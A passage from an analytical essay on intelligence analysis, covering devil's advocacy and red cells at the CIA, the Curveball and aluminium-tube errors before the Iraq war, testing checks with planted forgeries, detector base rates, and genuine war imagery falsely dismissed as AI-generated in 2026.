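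Experienced staff show a similar pattern. When 201 employees and managers made decisions in groups of three, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information.

Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. The study compared two kinds of formal dissent, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth's results.

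The participants in these experiments did not have to protect a career or keep working with the dissenter for years. The compensation experiment also guaranteed that everyone saw the dissenter's arguments. At the CIA, the sincere dissenter had strong arguments, but the most senior people may never have heard them in full.

Nemeth recommends a written exercise that comes closer to real disagreement. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then have to defend the memo under questioning. A language model could now write such a memo in a minute, but Nemeth thinks the exercise works by making its author think differently, so using a model would remove much of the benefit. An agency could have analysts write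 the memo first and then use a model to look for arguments they missed.

### Official challengers since 1973

The CIA began considering a permanent devil's advocate after it failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. In *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, Marchio (2023) recounts how William Colby, then the director, asked for an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff tried out a devil's advocate a few times and interviewed managers about making the role permanent.

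Most managers opposed it. Some said the role pushes a person into increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is acting. One asked what a policymaker could do with a second opinion that the agency did not believe. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are. According to the staff study, the proposals managers liked best were generally those least likely to have any real effect.

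In February 1975 Colby's deputy, General Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise. The agencies would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. When an error could seriously damage US interests, the advocate and the officer in charge of the paper would report to the director in writing. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

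A challenger can also make an assessment worse. In 1976 panels of outsiders, known as Team B, competed with the CIA's analysts to assess Soviet military power. The panels on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic that was soon leaked. The Silberman-Robb Commission later recommended contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome", but added that they should not always argue for a harder line.

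Tenet ordered the CIA to create its Red Cell two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted thought-provoking memos that made no claim to be authoritative. According to the blog Isegoria, the group included junior and senior analysts, a case officer and someone from the National Security Agency. Its three-page papers had titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave". Some specialists resented outsiders questioning their work, and one senior analyst thought the group was too male and too white to understand how people in developing countries might think.

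Marchio calls the Red Cell a success but doesn't identify a mistaken judgment that it corrected. A group meant to provoke thought is hard to evaluate, since most of the plots it imagines will never happen. In The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), former CIA officers draw lessons from the Red Cell's work. One of them, Robert Ovelmen, was its co-chief after the 2001 attacks. It is unclear whether the Red Cell still operates.

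Israel's military intelligence service also set up a devil's advocate office after 1973, and the CIA's journal reprinted an article about it in 1985. Israel was nevertheless surprised by Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. We cannot tell from the surprise alone whether the office failed to challenge the prevailing view or commanders disregarded its challenge. Israel needs different people in the office if they shared the prevailing view, but better challengers would make little difference if commanders disregarded them.

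### What a red cell could have added in 2002

The CIA already had a red cell during the Curveball dispute. By March 2003 it had reached report number 107, on using an offer of exile for Saddam. *Case Study* does not describe it as taking part in the dispute. That is unsurprising, because a group that imagines an adversary's choices has no particular reason to investigate an asylum seeker in Germany.

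A red cell could have helped more with the assumption that made Curveball believable. If its members had imagined themselves as Saddam, they might have realised that he could destroy his weapons and still want Iran to fear them. This would have given analysts another explanation for his evasiveness. But it would have been speculation, and the analysts could have set it aside as easily as they did the wall.

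The group chief had a stronger case than an assigned devil's advocate would have had, because she had the German warning and understood how sources behave. She needed a right to be heard more than new arguments. Wilson's 1975 proposal would have given her something close to that right. The Curveball case met the proposal's conditions, since the subject was vital and an error could help cause a war. Before the speech, Tenet would have received a single document stating both the group chief's case and the analyst's, and nobody would later have had to rely on memory.

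An agency would have to limit the right to report directly to the director, because directors cannot settle every argument about a source. It could reserve that right for cases where removing one source would change a major judgment. The executive assistant knew in December that Curveball was such a source.

### Tradecraft or politics?

The Silberman-Robb Commission blamed poor tradecraft and management for the Iraq failure. It questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them said political pressure had never made them change a judgment. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who held confidential interviews in late 2003, also found no such case. His definition of politicisation included officers who shade their judgments to please policymakers without being asked. But he thought the Iraq analysts had been under more pressure to produce work than any others in the agency's history.

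The commission was less reassuring about the climate inside the agencies. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre told it that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that didn't. When one of the analysts whose work in Iraq had exposed Curveball presented his findings in late 2003, his office director accused him of "making waves" and being "biased", and he later had to leave the centre. A chemical weapons analyst who had pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's programme also had to leave.

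Cirincione (2005), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, argues that this was plainly political, because managers were protecting a claim that the White House had used heavily. He also criticises the commission for not questioning the president, the vice president or, apparently, any senior official outside the agencies, which left it unable to establish what happened when Vice President Cheney repeatedly met CIA officers. Cirincione questions whether tradecraft can explain why the estimates changed so sharply in 2002, since the same managers using the same methods had produced more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001.

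The evidence had also changed. Curveball's reports arrived between 2000 and 2001, and closer satellite surveillance of Iraqi depots began in March 2002. Bad new evidence can make careless analysts more confident even without political pressure. But this is only part of the explanation. In May 2002 the White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons. When officials later tried to make that paper and the secret estimate consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's key judgments. The commission treats this as a fault in the drafting process, but that process began with the request for a public paper.

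The analysts were removed after the invasion, so their removal cannot have caused the 2002 estimate. It is better evidence of how the centre treated people who reached the right conclusion early. Colleagues who sensed the same attitude in 2002 could have kept quiet without being threatened, and they might not have described this as pressure when the commission asked. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of the centre's analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. The figure for all CIA analysts was 23 percent, so the problem was not confined to Iraq.

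Some complaints of suppression were weaker. Two Army intelligence analysts said that the estimate's manager had deliberately left out their lower figure of 10 to 100 tons for Iraq's chemical stockpile. The commission found that their organisation had several chances to record a dissent and used none of them.

The commission's finding is therefore convincing as an account of what analysts said about themselves, but much weaker as a judgment about whether politics influenced their conclusions, because staff who can guess which conclusion their managers want don't need to be ordered to reach it.

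### Pressure on US analysts in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports describe more direct pressure. *Trump fires senior CIA analyst on Russia* (Diakonov, 2025) relays an account in The Economist that President Trump had dismissed one of the CIA's most senior officers. She had coordinated work in 2016 on the report about Russian interference in the US election. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that intelligence officers are learning from firings and lost security clearances to stay silent if they want to keep their jobs.

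The CIA has also retracted analytic papers from 2015, 2020 and 2021, on subjects including women in white extremist movements and pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said that they fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality and that it had a duty to correct the record. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends the analysis in the extremism paper and sees the retractions as politicisation. A retraction for bias depends much more on who is judging than a recall after a source has lied, which others can check against facts such as a travel record. An agency that wants people to trust a retraction for bias should therefore publish its reasons for each paper.

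The office that coordinates the agencies has shrunk too. A former planner quoted in Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) thinks the cuts have gone much too far, although critics have long said the office was too large and did not work as intended. In November, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend analysts to the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint estimates. If fewer agencies took part, the council would have fewer people who knew enough to dissent. Ratcliffe can expect questions about politicisation from the incoming Democratic majority, according to Intelligence Online's *La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve du tsunami démocrate des midterms* (2026).

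These accounts come largely from critics and former officials, and they do not show that analysts accepted a particular forgery because they were afraid. But fear would help a forger who knows what a government wants to hear. An analyst takes little risk in exposing a fake that contradicts the president, but she may leave it to others to expose one that supports him.

### Planting forgeries to test the checks

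An agency that plants false reports to test its recall process could also count how many of them its staff catch. AI makes this easier, since a small team can now produce many realistic fakes.

The most obvious result of planting fakes is the catch rate, the share that someone flags. The agency also needs the false alarm rate, the share of comparable genuine items that people flag. Suppose its checks catch 60 percent of fakes and wrongly flag 10 percent of genuine items. The checks are then six times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine item, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of forgery.

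These rates would replace a guess in the worked example on corroboration. In that example, if a forgery arrived half the time and nobody could recognise it, a document raised the probability of a secret weapons programme from 50 to only 60 percent. With the checks just described, an undetected forgery arrives only 20 percent of the time, and a genuine document arrives and passes 45 percent of the time if the programme exists. A document that passes then raises the probability to 74 percent.

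The agency could also estimate how many real forgeries it misses. If it catches 60 percent of the planted forgeries and finds 30 real ones in a year, then about 50 real ones arrived and it missed 20. This assumes real forgeries are as hard to detect as planted ones. A hostile service may make better fakes than the testers do, so the number missed could be higher.

Small tests give very uncertain estimates. If staff catch 12 of 20 fakes, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53 to 67 percent. Even if they catch all 30 fakes in a test, their true miss rate could still be almost one in ten.

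The testers should plant more than documents. Only one of the main Iraq exhibits was forged, while several were invented testimony. A realistic test would include real photographs with false dates, several reports that secretly share an origin, and a trained volunteer who approaches an officer with a false life story. The agency should report the results for each kind separately, since good results on forged letters could hide poor results on invented people.

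The test should also track what happens to each warning after someone raises it. If a test counted only whether anyone became suspicious, the CIA would have passed it in the Curveball case, because its own operations officers doubted the source before the Iraq war. The test should record how long the first warning took, whether its wording softened, whether it reached everyone using the report, and whether the final reader would have seen it.

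Staff who know about such tests may dismiss a real warning as a planted one, so the testers need a duty officer who can immediately confirm whether an urgent item is theirs. The testers also need a sealed list of every fake and a way to remove all copies. Managers should not punish people who miss a fake, or staff will learn to flag everything.

It is unclear whether any intelligence agency runs tests of this kind. An agency that did would have good reason to keep the results secret, because an adversary who learned that it rarely caught a particular kind of forgery would know what to send.

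## The cost of rejecting true evidence

Staff who call every document a fake will catch every forgery that an agency plants, but they will also reject every genuine document. Anyone who decides whether to believe an item can make a false acceptance, which treats a fake as genuine, or a false rejection, which treats a genuine item as fake.

Most checks give a degree of suspicion, so someone has to decide how much is enough to reject an item. Some genuine photographs look odd because they are badly compressed, and some fakes look clean, so a stricter threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine items. An agency can reduce both errors only by getting better evidence, such as the bank's own log in the Busan case.

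False rejections are harder to discover than false acceptances. The United States learned that the informant Curveball had lied because it invaded Iraq and questioned his colleagues. An agency that discards a true report usually never learns of its error, so its record of past mistakes will undercount false rejections, and the lessons it draws will favour stricter checks. It could partly correct this by re-examining a sample of rejected items every year.

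A tighter check can also exclude far more than the fakes that prompted it. DW reports that some photo agencies blocked the Iranian agency SalamPix after its AI-manipulated pictures reached Der Spiegel and the broadcaster RTL. The precaution was sensible, but it also kept out any genuine photographs SalamPix had.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2002 most US agencies rejected true evidence about the aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. They had learned of the attempt in March 2001 and obtained samples from a shipment bound for Iraq. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iraq said they were for rockets.

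The evidence for rockets was strong. The new tubes were made of the same high-strength alloy that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 for its 81-millimetre Nasser rocket, and *Case Study* found that they also had exactly the same dimensions as the rocket. The Energy Department published those dimensions within the government in August 2001. Yet in September 2002 the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which employed the government's experts on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets, and this opinion made the CIA's analysts more confident. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser's dimensions.

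The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that they could be used to enrich uranium. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 war could do four to five times as much enrichment work. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that it had made aluminium rotors without much foreign help. This was a reasonable argument, and the Silberman-Robb Commission accepted that the centrifuge question was closer than the rocket question.

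The analysts treated the rocket explanation much less reasonably. The Army center called it "a poorly disguised cover story", and a CIA memorandum agreed that it was a cover story and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the agencies' disagreement. But Iraq would have said "rockets" whether the tubes were for rockets or for a secret centrifuge programme. The statement therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one and should have left the analysts' opinion unchanged, but they counted it as support for centrifuges. The commission concluded that they had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

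The 1996 declaration deserved much more weight, because Iraq had made it about five years before the purchase was discovered. If the match was part of a deception, Iraq would have had to choose a rocket tube's dimensions for its centrifuges and accept much worse performance. After the war Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had led Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, told investigators that rockets would not have been a very useful cover story, since Iraq had difficulty importing any goods.

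The analysts could have further tested their theory that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had probably copied its Nasser rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The CIA refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged the theory correct. The estimate also cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes made to looser tolerances.

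After the 1991 war, the analysts discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. In 2002 they feared being fooled again and became so strict about innocent explanations that they rejected a correct one.

The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets best explained the tubes, but it was still odd that Iraq had demanded very precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder ones made at home. The investigators attributed this largely to bureaucracy and engineers' fear of their superiors. True accounts often contain such oddities, so an analyst should not reject an account merely because part of it makes little sense.

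### Calling an unwelcome file AI-made

Suppose the same dispute took place today, and an Iraqi engineer sent the CIA a phone video of workers fitting the tubes to rockets. An analyst who believed the tubes were for centrifuges could say that someone had made the video with AI. This excuse is even easier to use than the cover story, because anyone with a laptop could have made the video, while Iraq would have needed some effort to disguise a centrifuge programme as a rocket programme.

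An analyst could use the possibility of AI forgery as an excuse to reject any video, whether it supports or contradicts the presence of centrifuges. If she raises it only against unwelcome files, the evidence she keeps will agree with her whether or not she is right. She can guard against this by writing down, before she examines a video, which results would persuade her that it is genuine. She should also examine welcome files the same way.

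If she rejects the video, she would need separate evidence that Iraq made it before treating it as proof that Iraq is staging a deception. A prankster, an exile or a rival government could have made it instead.

### How rare fakes produce false alarms

Even an analyst with no favourite theory can reject too much genuine evidence if she forgets that fakes may be rare. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 files, of which 1 percent are fake, and runs them through a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine files. The detector flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine files, so only about 16 percent of the 590 flagged files are fake. If the agency deleted every flagged file, it would lose about five genuine files for each fake it removed.

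If 20 percent of the files are fake, the same detector flags 1,900 of the 2,000 fakes and 400 of the 8,000 genuine files. The chance that a flagged file is fake is now 83 percent, because that chance depends on the share of fakes among the files as well as on the detector.

The table adds a lenient and a strict setting of the detector. Their rates are invented, as are those of the standard setting.

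| Setting | Files that are fake | Fakes missed | Genuine files flagged | Flagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 80% of fakes, flags 1% of genuine files | 1% | 20 | 99 | 45% |
| Standard: catches 95%, flags 5% | 1% | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Strict: catches 99%, flags 20% | 1% | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Lenient | 20% | 400 | 80 | 95% |
| Standard | 20% | 100 | 400 | 83% |
| Strict | 20% | 20 | 1,600 | 55% |

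When 1 percent of files are fake, switching from the standard setting to the strict one catches four more fakes and flags 1,485 more genuine files. When 20 percent are fake, the same switch catches 80 more fakes and flags 1,200 more genuine files, which may be worthwhile if someone has time to check the flagged files. An agency should therefore estimate the share of fakes separately for each channel.

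A flag is most useful as a reason to check the file again. If a second check with the same error rates examined the 590 flagged files in the original example, it would flag about 90 fakes and 25 genuine files, so 78 percent of the files flagged twice would be fake. A second detector would help much less if both detectors mistook heavy compression for AI, because they would flag many of the same genuine files.

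People who look for signs of AI by eye face the same problem. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users accused him of being AI-generated because the English words on his blanket were garbled. Image generators do garble text, but cheap blankets can also have garbled text printed on them, so the clue was much weaker than his accusers thought.

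A detector can also correctly find that AI was used on a picture while its user wrongly concludes that the picture is fake. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (December 2026) examined a picture of a US congressman watching football with his father. The picture had an AI watermark because someone had altered parts of it with AI to protect the family's privacy, and a version without the AI edits later became available. An intelligence source might blur a colleague's face with AI for a similar reason, and an agency that rejected every file with an AI watermark would lose that evidence.

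### The liar's dividend

When fakes are common, people who want to escape blame can exploit these doubts by calling genuine evidence fake. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) called this advantage the "liar's dividend" and argued that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes. Someone who has never heard of faked video has little reason to believe a politician who calls a real recording fake, but someone who has taken a course on deepfakes may think it possible.

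Chesney and Citron also connected the dividend to motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting what one wants to believe and finding fault with the rest. Deepfakes give people who reason this way a respectable excuse to reject true evidence. The two scholars were more optimistic about intelligence agencies, and thought the most capable ones were "in a good position" to weigh possible fakes. The tubes are a reason to doubt this, because the CIA had samples, laboratories and experts and still found an excuse to disregard evidence that contradicted its theory.

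Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether dismissing true evidence as fake works for politicians. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults real scandals in which politicians had made embarrassing or insensitive remarks. Participants either read about a scandal or watched it on video. In most of the experiments, some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake, while others saw no reply. The invented reply either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed the politician's opponents.

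Both replies helped the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. In the two experiments that compared text with video, they raised support by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect in this field. In the earlier experiment, 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. The claim also helped the politician more than an apology did.

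The replies failed against video except in November 2022, just after an election, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. But the experiments ended before convincing AI video became widely available, so people may now be more willing to believe that a real recording is fake. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the support gained by lying.

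The replies did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, and they generally did not reduce trust in the media. Some participants may have accepted the claim of fakery as a reason to keep supporting a politician they liked, without fully believing it. These were ordinary citizens judging politicians, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how trained analysts would react. But an agency should expect that a minister who dislikes an intelligence report may call it fake without being convinced that it is.

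Genuine evidence is now commonly dismissed as AI-generated in wartime, and in the 2026 Iran war this happened to both sides. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Alimardani and Rigot recount that some opposition accounts immediately called it AI-generated, although later checks confirmed that it was authentic. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) reports that social media accounts made the same false claim about a press conference by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

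Someone can also make a bad fake to discredit real pictures. In April 2024 an unknown person used AI to add a third leg to a picture of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. Others then shared the altered picture as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-made. An investigator found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

Distrust of the person who shares a recording can lead people to doubt the recording too. In May 2025 a video showed people in Gaza cheering as they waited for food at a site run by an American- and Israeli-backed foundation. Critics called it AI-generated, but the forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign of this. Alimardani and Rigot believe the footage is real but gave the false impression that Palestinians welcomed the foundation. An analyst who rejected the video as fake would have lost real evidence about conditions at the site.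 She needed to reject only the conclusion its publishers drew from it.

### Invented forensic proof

An accusation of fakery is more persuasive with a technical picture attached. The journalist Craig Silverman calls such pictures "forensic cosplay". *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two cases from March 2026 that show how people make these pictures.

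On 1 March the photographer Erfan Kouchari took pictures of victims after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted "heatmaps" of the photographs and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that AI had very likely made all the photographs. A real forensic heatmap uses colour to mark the irregular parts of an image. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed the posted heatmaps, said they did not mark any meaningful fault. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, thought the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated, partly because their legend read "Low / High / Map".

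Kouchari posted his original pictures beside his heavily edited versions. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, provided better evidence because he had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. The two men worked for the same picture service, so they were not fully independent, but a forger would have needed to make two sets of pictures that matched from different angles. The service distributed Kouchari's photographs through the French agency Abaca Press, which had also passed on the manipulated pictures from SalamPix. A newspaper that blocked everything from Abaca would have lost these genuine photographs.

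The other case involved a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran celebrating the country's new supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said it had found signs of manipulation and posted an error level analysis. This method resaves a JPEG image and maps how much each part changes, because an edited area may have been compressed differently from the rest. The account had run it on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the picture. Saving a screenshot recompresses the whole image, so the result showed nothing about the original. The thread still got more than 600,000 views.

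According to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, the newspaper called the photograph genuine and the analysis "fundamentally flawed". PolitiFact (2026) also found the image authentic. The following month, Eyal Yakoby, one of the commentators who had spread the accusation, posted a picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran that fact-checkers identified as AI-generated. He may not have known that this picture was fake, but it damaged Iran's government, while the real one he had doubted suited the government.

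The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* presents the two false analyses as part of Iran's information campaign. That seems unlikely, because both of the photographs they attacked helped the Iranian government. One showed civilian victims of strikes on Tehran, and the other showed a crowd cheering Iran's new leader. The people known to have spread the accusation against the crowd photograph were critics of the government. The article is more convincing when it warns that verification has become a target.

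An intelligence agency could receive a false analysis of this kind too. A hostile service that wanted to hide a real weapons plant could wait until a genuine photograph of it leaked, then publish a technical report claiming the photograph was fake. This might be easier than forging good evidence that the plant did not exist, because few readers know what a proper analysis looks like.

An analyst who receives a report that a photograph is fake should check it as she would any other report. She needs to know who ran the test and on which file, and she should repeat it on the earliest copy she can find. She should also run it on a few photographs known to be genuine, preferably from the same camera and with the same compression. If those also test as fake, the result for the disputed photograph is not evidence of forgery.

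### Stakes and time

How certain an agency needs to be before it acts depends on the harm that each error would do. If acting on a true report and ignoring a false one both count as costing nothing, a government should act when the probability that the report is true exceeds

cost of acting on a false report / (cost of acting on a false report + cost of ignoring a true one)

Suppose a file warns that missiles will hit a base tonight. If leaving everyone in bed during an attack would do 99 times as much harm as sending them to shelters needlessly, the commander should order them to the shelters when the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. Even a flagged file could justify that order. In the example where 20 percent of files are fake, 17 percent of flagged files are genuine. If half of genuine warnings are correct and fake ones never are, the chance of an attack after a flagged warning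 is about 9 percent.

Now suppose a document is the main evidence for starting a war. If fighting a war on false evidence does 19 times as much harm as delaying when the evidence is true, the government needs to be more than 95 percent sure that the evidence is true. A document that passes the detector would not meet that threshold on its own. In the same collection, almost 99 percent of the files that pass are genuine, but a genuine document can still be wrong. If 80 percent of genuine documents of this kind are correct, the claim has only a 79 percent chance of being true.

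These estimates of harm are invented, and officials would argue about the real ones. Some would say that ignoring a nuclear programme could do more harm than an unnecessary war, which would lower the threshold. But in 2002 the government had other choices. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that autumn, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The CIA could also have obtained the Medusa's specifications before the invasion in March 2003. A government that can get better evidence within months should count only the harm from that delay, not the harm from ignoring the threat forever.

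A warning of an attack tonight leaves no such time, so the commander should act first and keep checking, but take only precautions that he can reverse. Bombing the supposed attacker would start a war on evidence that he had not had time to examine. A low threshold for bombing would let a forger start a war with one convincing file. Israeli prosecutors feared something similar when they charged a 19-year-old with selling Iran a forged attack plan.

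False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. During the Israeli strikes of June 2025, many Iranians distrusted Israel's warnings to leave civilian areas, and Alimardani and Rigot say this distrust increased the danger to them. Iranians had decades of experience with official lies, and fake emergency alerts were circulating alongside the real ones. If a commander sends people to shelters every night on weak evidence, they may stay in bed on the night of the attack. The commander should count that risk among the harms of a false alarm.

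The stakes should affect what a government does, but not the probability that its analysts report. An analyst in 2002 who feared another surprise like the one in 1991 could reasonably have urged more inspections even if she thought the tubes were probably for rockets. If she raised the probability she gave to a nuclear programme because missing one would be terrible, the president might count the same danger again when he decided what to do.
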